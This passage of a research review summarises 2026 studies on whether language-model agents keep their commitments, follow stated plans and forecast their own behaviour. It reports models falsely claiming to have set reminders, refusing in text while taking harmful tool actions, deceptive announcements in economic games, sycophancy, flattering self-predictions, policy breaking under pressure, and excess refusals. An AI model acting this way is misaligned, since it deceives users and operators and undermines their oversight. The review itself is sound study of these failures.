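A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" may have no way of running again until the user writes. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often models make such promises. They collected 293 requests for something to happen later, such as a reminder to pay the rent, and gave them to models in five deployments with different tools. A reply failed if it promised something the deployment couldn't do, claimed to have done something that no tool had done, or promised something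 feasible without calling the tool needed for it.

The table shows the combined failure rates of four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

| Deployment | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools (clock, calculator, document search) | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between chats | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass requests to human staff | 23.7% |

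Without tools, 37.2% of replies contained a promise that nothing could carry out, and another 8.7% made a false claim such as "Done! I've set a reminder." GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of replies in the same deployment and made no false claims. It usually told users that it couldn't do what they asked or explained how they could do it themselves.

An agent breaches the norm of possibility when it intends something it believes it can't do, so some of the failures may not be breaches. The models had no information about when they would run, and a model that wrongly believes it can send reminders doesn't breach the norm by intending to send them. Tang and colleagues also tested each deployment with a short paragraph of facts about the model's situation. Models without tools were told that they ran only when the user sent a message, could not act afterwards, would not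 remember the conversation and could not contact anyone. With these paragraphs, the failure rate fell from 45.9% to 25.0% for the open-weight models and from 4.4% to 1.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Ignorance of their situation therefore seems to explain nearly half of the open-weight models' failures. The remaining failures are better evidence that these models breach the norm, because the models had been given the facts.

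In the deployment with a scheduler, however, the paragraph of facts made almost no difference. Tang and colleagues explain that telling a model what it cannot do between messages does not tell it to use the tool it has. That may be why some promises without a tool call persisted, but it doesn't explain the other failures. Most of those came from requests that a scheduler can't fulfil, such as remembering an allergy for the next chat, even though the paragraph included the fact that the model would not remember past conversations.

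Lack of instruction doesn't fully explain the missing calls either. With a scheduler available, the open-weight models failed to make the tool call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one. (This excludes replies that were really asking for a detail, such as the time of the reminder.) Tang and colleagues then tried a longer prompt, which instructed models to call the right tool immediately and never to promise a later action they hadn't scheduled. The prompt reduced failures by 4.4 percentage points but did not reduce the share of promises without a call. It also added 8.8 points to the rate at which the models refused requests they could have fulfilled.

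A model can write "I'll remind you at 9" without making the tool call that would schedule the reminder, because nothing in how it generates text forces it to do both. When given a scheduler, Llama 3.1 8B made promises without the call in 9.6% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 1.2%, and Gemma 4 12B in none. Such promises breach the norm on means, at least if the model intends what it says, because it has announced an end and left out a step it could have taken at once.

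Checking each reply and having the model rewrite the failures worked better. It lowered the failure rate by 42.5 points without tools and by 12.5 points with a scheduler, where refusals rose slightly. The rewrites removed promises and never added a tool call. Giving up an end is one of the two ways to satisfy the norm on means, but a user who wanted a reminder still doesn't get one.

The exact failure rates are uncertain. GPT-6.1 Sol judged every reply, including its own, and tended to find more failures than human annotators did. If the humans were right in every such disagreement, the open-weight models without tools would still have failed at least 31.5% of the time. The rates also depend on the mix of requests. Without tools, the failure rate was 51.7% for requests made from templates, which were just over half of the total, and 26.2% for requests based on real voice-assistant commands.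 Empty promises were rare in chat logs from 2023 and 2024 because few users asked for anything to happen later.

Sometimes an agent has to work out for itself that a goal is impossible. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gave four models 50 planning problems in ordinary language, each with a hidden formal version that determined whether a solution existed. Ten had no solution. The models recognised this in under 10% of episodes, although they almost never gave up on a solvable problem. This is weaker evidence of a breach than when a model makes a promise it can't keep after reading the facts about its runtime. It can be hard to see that no plan will work, and an agent that has missed the obstacle isn't inconsistent if it keeps trying.

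### Whether the intention came before the report

A model may also describe an earlier intention that it never had. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this with a guessing game. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B were each shown ten numbered options and told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Shkolnikov later asked which option they had chosen and read the probability each model gave to every possible answer.

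The answers were spread across the ten options, but every run of the same game contained exactly the same text up to the point where the model had supposedly chosen. A network with fixed weights computes the same internal state from the same text, so the model could not have chosen 3 in one run and 8 in another by that point. Any difference between runs arose later, when the model's answer was sampled.

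If the shared state contained the same choice in every run, the model should give that option nearly all the probability when asked, as it did in the control conditions, where the context contained a choice.

| What the context contained | What the model reported |
|---|---|
| Only the instruction to choose secretly | Answers spread across the ten options |
| A statement that its secret choice was option 8 | Option 8, with a probability of about 99.9% |
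| A choice the model had already sampled | The same choice, in about 99% of cases |

The overall result was the same when other controls changed the wording of the question or added a choice from an earlier game as a distraction. The models' explanations also followed the choice already named. When asked why they had chosen an option, they gave reasons for that one, and when the prompt had supplied both a choice and a reason, they repeated that reason.

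These results also affect how to interpret apparent changes of mind. Luo and colleagues asked models about a secret choice at several points in a game, and took the changing answers as evidence that the models' beliefs were drifting. Shkolnikov found similar drift in the answers when no choice existed, and almost none when the context contained a choice.

The experiments show that models can keep a choice that is in their context, and that a later report is not good evidence that an earlier choice existed. They do not show that models invent every intention they have not written down. The game gave models no reason to prefer one option over another, whereas a forecast of rain is a reason to book the hall. A model that has read the forecast may already be disposed to book the hall in every run, and could report that disposition correctly. A model can also make a choice before its visible answer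 by writing it in a reasoning trace, and can report that choice later if the trace stays in the context.

The tense of the question matters too. Peacocke points out that people can answer "what do you intend to do?" by deciding what to do, and the same could be true of models. If a model settles on option 7 when asked what it intends, its answer may be a good one. But "what did you choose?" is about the past, and the model can't answer it truthfully by choosing now.

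### Norms that still need a test

These experiments tested the norm of possibility most directly. They tested the norm on means only by checking for a necessary tool call, and they did not test whether a model's separate intentions are consistent. The planning problems required the steps of a single plan to fit together, but did not give the agent a second plan that might conflict with the first. To test consistency directly, a researcher could have an agent commit its whole budget to a caterer and then ask it to book the hall. The researcher would also have to check that the agent knew how much money it had, because two plans that conflict given the facts can still be consistent given what the agent believes.

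Stability has been at most partly tested. Shkolnikov's models kept a choice through several turns, but they had no reason to change it, and a model can repeat a number from its context without being committed to it. A fuller test would offer an agent that had already chosen a hall another one that is $5 cheaper, which should not make it reconsider, and then report a flood, which should. The test would also include an agent that had not yet chosen a hall. If both agents chose the cheaper hall equally often, having a plan would have made no difference to the choice.

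The comparison would need care because models can stick to earlier answers for bad reasons, as Gemma 3 12B did when it could see its own first answer. Bratman's norm for intentions requires some attachment to an earlier decision, so the question is whether the model abandons the plan when the reasons against it become strong enough. The toxin puzzle needs a separate test, since none of these experiments rewarded a model just for having an intention.

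## Whether models carry out the plans they state

Suppose the party-planning model expects rain and writes "I'll book the hall once the guest list is final", but it never books the hall and Saturday's party is held outside in the rain. The model may have failed to act on its belief, choosing as though it didn't expect rain. It may have decided to book the hall and then immediately done something else. Or it may have started on its plan and lost track of the booking over the following days. Researchers test for these failures separately because a model can be reliable in one respect and unreliable in another.

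An agent is sometimes right to abandon its plan. If it planned to book a hall for a party and the host cancels the party, it shouldn't book the hall. Counting departures from a plan therefore mixes revision, in which the agent changes the plan because of a relevant new fact, with neglect, in which the agent fails to act even though nothing relevant has changed. A researcher can tell them apart by keeping the plan the same and varying the news the agent receives.

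| News before the list is final | Agent books the hall | Agent doesn't book |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Follows through | Neglects the plan |
| The host cancels the party | Ignores the news | Revises the plan |
| A stranger says "don't bother" | Follows through | Gives up without good reason |

Only an agent that responds to the reasons passes all three of these tests, since one that never abandons a plan passes just two and one that abandons every plan passes just the third.

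### From belief to action

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the model gpt-oss-20b in a maze drawn with text characters, a 9 × 9 grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. At each step the model saw the whole grid, wrote a reasoning trace and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers collected 3,194 moves from 200 runs.

They used probes on the network's internal activity to estimate where the model took itself to be, and whether it took itself to have the key and the door to be open. They also inferred how much it valued each position from the moves it chose. The belief-action gap is then

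gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move taken

with both values calculated from the model's estimated beliefs. Suppose the probes give a 70% chance that the model thinks it is in square A and a 30% chance for square B. Moving up is worth 10 from A and nothing from B, while moving left is worth 4 from either. The expected values are 7 for up and 4 for left, so a model that moves left has a gap of 3. Uncertainty about the square has a separate cost. A model that knew its square would go up from A and left from B, for an average of 8.2, so that knowledge would be worth another 1.2.

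The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it reasoned. Clearer beliefs don't seem to explain the improvement, because the probes identified the model's exact square 35% of the time before reasoning and only 13% afterwards. The value of knowing the true state rose from 0.214 to 0.314, which cancelled about half of the gain.

The gap may have fallen partly because of how the researchers estimated the values. They fitted the values to the model's own moves, separately for moves made with and without reasoning. The fitted values predicted 45% of new moves after reasoning and 29% before it, when guessing would get 25%. Moves that are easier to predict tend to produce a smaller gap, even if the model isn't using its beliefs any better.

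The researchers also interrupted 1,276 reasoning traces at many points and made the model choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the trace (median 0.49). In the 753 traces where the model clearly committed to the move in writing, its preference had nearly always settled beforehand. The rest of the trace could still affect the choice, however. Adding an unexplained statement that the second-choice move was correct often reversed the preference. It did so in 62.5% of cases even when the model had given its eventual move a probability of at least 95%.

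Changes in preference rarely followed changes in what the model reported about the maze. The researchers asked the model about six facts, such as whether there was a wall to the left. Across 682 changes of preferred move, any answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

In three cases, the model chose to walk into a wall, although in a separate run it correctly reported that the direction was blocked. The researchers picked these cases from known failures, so the cases don't show how often this happens. Asking about the wall may also have made the model check something it had overlooked when choosing its move.

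There is more direct evidence that internal states can determine what a model answers. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and a false claim about the answer, such as that New York is the capital of France. While the models reasoned, the researchers measured how prominent each candidate answer was, meaning how often they could read it from the internal activity. The more prominent candidate predicted the final answer, and strengthening one candidate changed the answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases. In the maze, by contrast, a targeted change to internal activity produced the intended move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random change of the same size. The difference may come from the methods or from the tasks, since giving an answer is simpler than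 finding a way through a maze.

### From a stated decision to the next action

Models usually carry out a decision they have written down if the action comes immediately afterward. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play poker and compared the decision stated in each response with the move submitted. The apparent rate of mismatch depended greatly on how the software identified the stated decision.

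| Model | Decision inferred from ordinary text | Decision read from an explicit tag |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |

The tag was a separate line that began "DECISION:". The software that read ordinary text searched for phrases such as "should raise" and used the last one it found. When a player writes "raising is stronger, though I could call", which mentions two moves, the software can easily pick the wrong one. High rates of inconsistency from this kind of text search may therefore mostly measure the software's mistakes. Wang does not extend this criticism to tests of explanations that insert a known influence. Those tests don't depend on guessing the decision from the text.

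The tag may also have made the models more consistent, since it put the decision in the context just before the move. Either way, asking for a tagged decision is useful to an operator who wants to know what an agent is about to do.

The larger problem was that Haiku's decisions often didn't follow from its reasoning. In a further test, Haiku had to state its chance of winning, the chance it needed to break even, the rule for choosing a move, and its decision. It once put its chance of winning at 42% and the break-even chance at 16.7%. It restated the rule, which was to raise whenever its chance of winning was more than 5 points above the break-even chance, but then decided only to call, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Such misapplications accounted for about a third of the errors that Wang could interpret, and 99.5% of them were too cautious. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically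 cut misapplications from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

The rule was a simplification, so Haiku's caution could be sound poker in some hands. But its decision still contradicted the rule it had just given as the basis for that decision.

What models say and what they do can differ more often when the statement is ordinary prose and the action is a tool call. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which models made substantive tool calls. In 8.57% of them, according to a judge model, the tested model refused or raised an ethical objection in its text but still took the harmful action. The rate was 50% for Llama 4 Scout and 1% for GPT-4.1. Someone who read only the text could mistake these cases for safe refusals.

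### A commitment that every model states

Operators may also ask an agent for a general commitment before giving it any work. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked three models how they would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure to break it. The models then faced such a conflict in one of 12 regulated fields, chose what to do, and chose again after the user pushed back. Another model rated the strength of each stated commitment from 1 to 5.

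| Model | Runs with a commitment rated 4 or 5 | Runs that later broke policy |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 5.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 2.9% |

The models followed policy in at least 93.8% of these runs, so their commitments were mostly true. But a strong commitment was equally likely whether the model went on to follow policy or break it, so it provided no evidence about which would happen (a Bayes factor of 1).

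The commitments also did not reflect a change in context that affected behaviour. Gemma followed policy in 97.1% of runs when its context included a description of a rule-abiding assistant and memories of resisting pressure, and in 91.2% without them. Its stated commitment was strong in every run of both versions. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a more specific question might have produced more varied answers. They asked about a hypothetical conflict before the models had seen the situation that would put them under pressure, so the replies were partly forecasts.

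### From a declared plan to conduct over many steps

An agent has many chances to depart from its plan during a long task. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models choose one of four ways to plan and then write a plan for each task. The model could fix every step in advance (predefined), revise the remaining steps as it went (sequential), divide the task into smaller goals (hierarchical), or try several plans and pick the best result (search). The researchers then put the plan in the context of an ordinary agent that chose one action at a time, and nothing forced the agent to follow it.

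| Type of task | Runs that kept the declared structure |
|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld) | 22–27% |
| Web browsing (Mind2Web) | 28–45% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25% |
| Tasks on working websites (WebArena) | 42–68% |

The ranges cover the three models. The paper's summary gives 22% to 45% for the first three types of task, which leaves out the 12% result for Gemma 4 26B on software. Agents kept the structure of longer plans less often. On household tasks, they kept it for 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven.

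These figures don't measure how often agents neglected their plans, because a run passed only if the agent carried out every step the checking program could score, in the declared order. The agent could take other actions in between. But if it planned to look in the fridge and then found the milk on the table, it would fail for sensibly skipping the fridge. The program also agreed only modestly with two human annotators, scoring 0.31 and 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with each other about as little (0.35), so it may often be unclear whether an agent has followed its plan.

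Oota and colleagues also built four programs, one to make the agent follow each way of planning. On household tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate rose from 48% to 56% with the program that followed a fixed plan, to 63% with the one that could revise its plan, and to 92% with the search program, the best of the four. The search program runs several complete attempts and keeps the best one, so its gain doesn't come only from sticking to a plan. On software tasks, two of the three models did better with the fixed plan, so there is no general answer to how much freedom an agent should have to revise its plan.

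For plans that come from the developer, there is better evidence that some departures are neglect. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs by agents that were fixing software. The standard plan told them to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduced the fault, edit the code, and check the repair. The researchers scored each run with

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

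Coverage is the share of planned stages that appear, and order is the share that appear in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds stages that weren't in the plan. An agent that finds the code, edits it and stops has a coverage of 0.5, an order score of 0.5 and a fidelity of 1, so its compliance is about 0.63.

Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and led to more successful repairs. The reminders contained no new facts about the fault, so they shouldn't have changed much if the agents had departed from the plan for good reasons. Some departures were therefore probably neglect, although the agents may also have taken the repetition as a sign that the developer cared about the plan. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction stage, but its departures look more like adaptation because it seemed to adjust its approach to the difficulty of the problem.

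Following a plan helps only if the plan is good. Agents with a poor plan fixed fewer faults than agents with no plan. Removing a stage from the standard plan also hurt performance, even when the agent had usually ignored that stage. A plan can therefore influence an agent's work in ways that the agent's compliance score doesn't measure.

### Intentions that have to wait

Some plans require an agent to wait and then act at the right moment. Psychologists call this ability prospective memory. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested it with a simulated week of everyday life. At each of 80 steps, an agent chose what to do next and decided whether any earlier task was now due, such as taking medicine at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opened. Some tasks changed or were no longer wanted by the time they were due, and some cues appeared only if the agent checked a clock, an inbox or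 another source.

The main score counts both missed tasks and actions at the wrong time:

F1 = 2 × correct actions / (2 × correct actions + wrong actions + missed tasks)

An agent that does 7 of 10 due tasks and takes 4 wrong actions scores 14 / (14 + 4 + 3), or about 67%. The eight models averaged 60.0% without help and 65.1% when they could switch on regular reminders to check for news. GPT-5.4 with optional reminders scored highest, at 79.1%.

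Automatic reminders every half hour made the agents act more often, at both the right and the wrong times. They completed 47% of the tasks whose instructions had changed, up from 38%, but their wrong actions rose from 199 to 489 across the eight models. Agents completed no more than half of the tasks they heard about on one day and had to do on another, in any set-up. That figure is rough because there were only seven such tasks, all in the same simulated week.

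An agent can remember an intention and still act on it too early. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has to share slides once they are approved. A discussion of revisions may remind the assistant of the request even though nobody has approved the slides. The paper's system stores each goal with its condition and separately checks whether the latest event meets that condition. On PM-Bench, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of completed tasks from 43% to 70% and cut its false-alarm rate from 22.5% to 10%. A standard system that retrieves relevant notes raised a smaller Claude Haiku model's share of completed tasks from 48% to 57%, but also raised its false-alarm rate from 57.5% to 75%.

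*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) most clearly distinguishes revising a plan from neglecting it. In a team chat, one person had asked for something, such as a room booking once an agenda was final. The chat already contained the agent's promise to do it. In some versions nobody cancelled the request, in some the requester did, and in others someone with no authority over it did. These are the results when the agents were not told who could cancel.

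| Model | Dropped it though nobody cancelled | Did it after the requester cancelled | Dropped it on the word of someone without authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 69% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8% | 39% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 39% | 61% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 0% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 8% | 58% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% | 28% |

Llama dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them as when someone without authority had, so it seems mostly to have forgotten them. Qwen3.5-9B typically acknowledged the requester's cancellation but still carried out the task a few turns later. Qwen3.8-27B always respected the requester's direct cancellation, but it also dropped many promises when someone without authority cancelled them. One task left out the text that the agent was supposed to post, and several models reasonably asked for it, so some of the drops in the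 first column were not due to forgetting.

A paragraph explaining who could cancel a promise reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of dropping promises without authorisation from 28% to 1%. With the same paragraph, GPT-6 Luna gave in less often to people without authority (24%) but more often did things that the requester had cancelled (36%). Having agents keep a written record of each promise and its status worked better at preventing cancelled work, and eliminated it in four of the five models tested. The researchers wrote the promises themselves, so the experiment measures how models handle a commitment in their context, whether or not they would have made it.

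### Promises that pay to break

Tang and colleagues studied promises that an agent has no means of keeping, but an agent may also break its word because it gains by doing so. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six games from economics. In one, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, while a cheap one gives $5 and costs $2. Each diner does better by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order, because the others pay most of the extra cost. But if everyone orders it, each diner gains $2, compared with $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish.

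Each model received all the players' announcements, including its own, and then chose its real move. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. Models took 72.9% of opportunities to gain without harming the group, compared with 38.4% of opportunities to gain by harming it. The two kinds of opportunity arose in different games, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily show concern for others.

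The 56.6% figure is a poor estimate of how often models break promises they have chosen to make. The researchers assigned the announcements, and their rules included the instruction "Your goal is to maximize your final payout." A model that followed this instruction would break any promise that would lower its payout if kept. Most of the models' explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise, but the researchers had asked only for brief reasoning.

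*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, let models make their own announcements. In each of ten rounds, five agents wrote private plans, announced their moves publicly and then acted. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort any player made, but it did so 61.9% of the time in a game where one player had to make a sacrifice for the group. GPT-5.2 broke its word in 96.7% of cases in the restaurant game and 15.3% in the effort game. A model's record in one situation is therefore weak evidence of whether it will keep its promises in another.

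In the settings where agents broke promises most often, their private plans had already described the real move in more than 90% of cases. The agents followed their private plans, and their public announcements were misleading. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the game that needed a volunteer, where its private plans had included only 4.5% of its broken promises. It may have changed its plan after seeing the other players' announcements, since a player gains nothing by volunteering if someone else will.

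Agents sometimes break promises without trying to exploit others. In the restaurant game, Llama 4 Maverick agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. This left their group better off than the GPT-5.2 agents, who all ordered the expensive dish. Some mismatches may come from confusion about the game. In one exchange in *From Apology to Action* (2026), a Claude agent proposed that both players cooperate and then defected while its opponent cooperated. In another, a Claude agent described mutual defection as cooperation, so it may have misunderstood what it was offering to do.

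## Whether models can predict their own behaviour

Before giving a model a job, an operator may want to know how it would act in situations it hasn't faced yet. Suppose a host asks the party-planning model how often it would give in if a guest kept insisting on an outdoor party, and the model answers "about 5% of the time". This is a forecast rather than an announced decision, and the host could check it by running the model many times with an insistent guest. If the model gives in 6% of the time, its forecast was accurate, but this doesn't show that it has any information specific to itself. Perhaps most AI assistants give in about 6% of the time, and the model learned this from text about them.

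### What a self-prediction has to beat

To test for self-knowledge, researchers compare a model's forecast with forecasts that don't depend on it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used four comparisons:

- the average measured behaviour of other models
- the model's answer to the same question about "capable AI agents in general"
- the forecast of an outside analyst (another model) that had read the same record of the model's behaviour
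- other models' answers about themselves.

If a model has information about itself that doesn't apply to assistants generally, its self-prediction should be more accurate than its answer about AI agents in general. If it also has information that outsiders lack, its self-prediction should be more accurate than the analyst's prediction.

The researchers measured how each model's behaviour varied across conditions. In the sycophancy test, for example, each condition was an exam subject, and they counted how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed. They scored predictions mainly by their correlation with the measured rates, which is 1 if predictions and rates rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if they are unrelated. Because correlation ignores whether predictions are too high or too low overall, they measured this overall error separately.

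A model can show self-knowledge only where its behaviour differs from other models'. The researchers estimated how much of the behaviour was specific to each model with

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average of the others, and c is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. It was only about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions, because the models mostly struggled with the same subjects, so a failure to show self-knowledge there means little. In a simulation of airline customer service, where users pressed the model to break company policy, it was about 0.97.

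### Self-descriptions that fit any assistant

The nine evaluations covered exam accuracy, sycophancy, reward hacking, demographic bias, lying under pressure, the use of forbidden tools, two kinds of behaviour in the airline simulation, and extreme scenarios such as blackmail. The twelve entries were six small or mid-sized models and two versions each of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, one with reasoning and one without. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured behaviour. A dash means the main results include no such comparison.

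| Information given | Model about itself | Model about AI agents in general | Outside analyst | Other models about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.10 |
| Model's record in other conditions | 0.19 | – | 0.28 | – |
| Exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | – | 0.35 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general. With the exact items, the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be chance. The average behaviour of other models, which requires no questions, had a correlation of 0.53.

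The analyst's advantage over the models was larger than chance would explain, but the analyst was Claude Sonnet 4, which may be better than some of the tested models at reading a record. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had six models read one another's records as well as their own. The correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's, so the useful information was in the record.

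A model asked about AI agents in general might still answer by imagining itself. To make this less likely, the researchers rewrote the instructions so they no longer addressed the model as "you". The predictions were about as accurate as before. But the test items had to stay the same, so a model could still have worked out its own response to them.

After the researchers allowed for other models' behaviour, self-predictions based on the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with what the model did, mostly because of the tests of bias and sycophancy. This weak correlation could reflect a little self-knowledge, but it could also come from the model noticing features of the items that affected it more than the other models.

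Models predicted different rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that had read only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves, and models that had seen the exact items predicted rates 9 points lower. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models predicted higher rates for themselves, so the bias is towards flattering answers rather than low ones. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

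Models may make flattering predictions about themselves partly because of how they interpret the question. In one comparison, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about AI agents in general. The researchers suggest that models treat "would you?" as a request for a statement of policy and the general question as a request for an estimate. If so, "I would never use the forbidden tool" could be a sincere statement of intention but a poor forecast.

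Frontier models did not clearly predict their own behaviour better than smaller models. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was 0.02 higher for frontier models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which leaves room for a modest improvement. With the exact items, the correlations were 0.36 for frontier models and 0.32 for smaller ones, but the frontier models did just as well when asked about AI agents in general.

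### Evidence for privileged access

Earlier experiments found that models can predict some things about themselves better than other models can. Binder, Chua and colleagues introduced the standard test in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model on about 30,000 questions about its own responses, such as "What would be the second character of your output?", and trained a different model on the same facts about the first. Both models then predicted the first model's responses on new tasks, without writing any reasoning. If the training examples contain everything useful for prediction, the first model should have no advantage.

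| Model being predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The advantage held in both directions, so a difference in capability can't explain it. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it to imitate some of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Although they gave it no new examples of self-prediction, its predictions matched its new behaviour (35.4%) better than its old behaviour (21.7%).

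Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for the same advantage without any special training. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks, and models again have to answer without reasoning:

- predict a particular word of their own reply
- predict which side of an ethical dilemma they would choose after reasoning about it
- work out which of several similar prompts produced one of their replies
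- guess a secret word from clues that they wrote in a separate conversation.

Overall, models did better on their own outputs than other models did (p = 0.021). But only the tasks on words and dilemmas test whether a model can predict its own behaviour. A model could do well at guessing from its own clues without knowing anything about itself, just because the copy that wrote the clues and the copy that guesses make the same associations between words.

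When GPT-5.2 was asked which side of a dilemma it would choose after reasoning, its answers were closer to its eventual choices than the answers it gave when simply told to choose. It may have had some access to where its reasoning would lead, or the question may have made it consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues propose something like the second explanation for a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, whose attention was spread more widely over the text when it had to predict its choice.

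Models' explanations of their own behaviour provide related evidence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations from models in other families did, even when those models were stronger. Access to its own reasoning trace could explain some of this advantage, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such traces, also had an advantage.

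A self-prediction advantage doesn't have to come from looking inward. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that differences between two models could produce one, since models tend to predict similar models better and every model is most similar to itself. Lindsey concludes that models do predict themselves better, but attributes this to their access to their own learned concepts rather than to any awareness of their own processing. Singh and colleagues add that a model in Binder's test could simply simulate its response to the prompt. This resembles answering "do you believe it will rain?" by thinking about the weather, and it would be good enough for an operator who wants a forecast of the model's behaviour.

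### One reply or a general tendency

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked about different things. Binder and colleagues mostly asked models to predict a short reply to one prompt, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked how often a model would do something across many prompts. When Binder and colleagues tried longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story, models did no better than a guess based on their most common answer. The two teams' results on sycophancy also agree. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would give in to users, but GPT-4o, trained on the same facts, was 76.5% accurate at predicting what Llama would do.

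Blandfort and Pawar tested this explanation by repeating Binder's kind of training on four models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting single replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its general tendencies hardly changed (0.18 before, 0.19 after). The other three models showed a similar pattern. They hypothesise that the network already computes something about its next reply when it reads a prompt, so training only has to connect that information to its prediction. But no single computation contains the model's average behaviour over hundreds of prompts.

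This can't be the whole explanation, since the models in the main experiment also saw the exact test items and could have predicted their replies one by one. The controls also matter, because Binder and colleagues compared a model's predictions about itself with those of another model that had learned about it from examples, while Blandfort and Pawar added the question about AI agents in general. A model could predict its own behaviour better than another model does, yet no better than if it had guessed what a typical assistant would do. The studies also tested different behaviours. Two models may easily differ in the second letter of a reply, but they may have learned similar habits about giving in to users.

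### Forecasts when the situation changes

A useful forecast should change when the situation changes in a way that affects the model's behaviour. But the commitments that Kang and colleagues collected were equally strong whether or not the context made the model more likely to follow policy.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested many prompt edits on behaviour found mostly in real conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers also trained models to predict whether a given edit would substantially change their own behaviour. The trained models improved considerably on new cases and on prompts from a different source, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw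 only the conversation and the proposed edit.

That training taught models to recognise which changes matter, but it didn't show that they have any special access to themselves. When Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on facts about the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. An operator could therefore get similar forecasts from a separate model.

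A model can badly mispredict its own answers when it has to imagine not knowing something it has just read. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and compared their answers with those they gave when the person's race and gender were left out. The table shows the average distance from those blind answers in log odds.

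| Instruction when race and gender were included | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |

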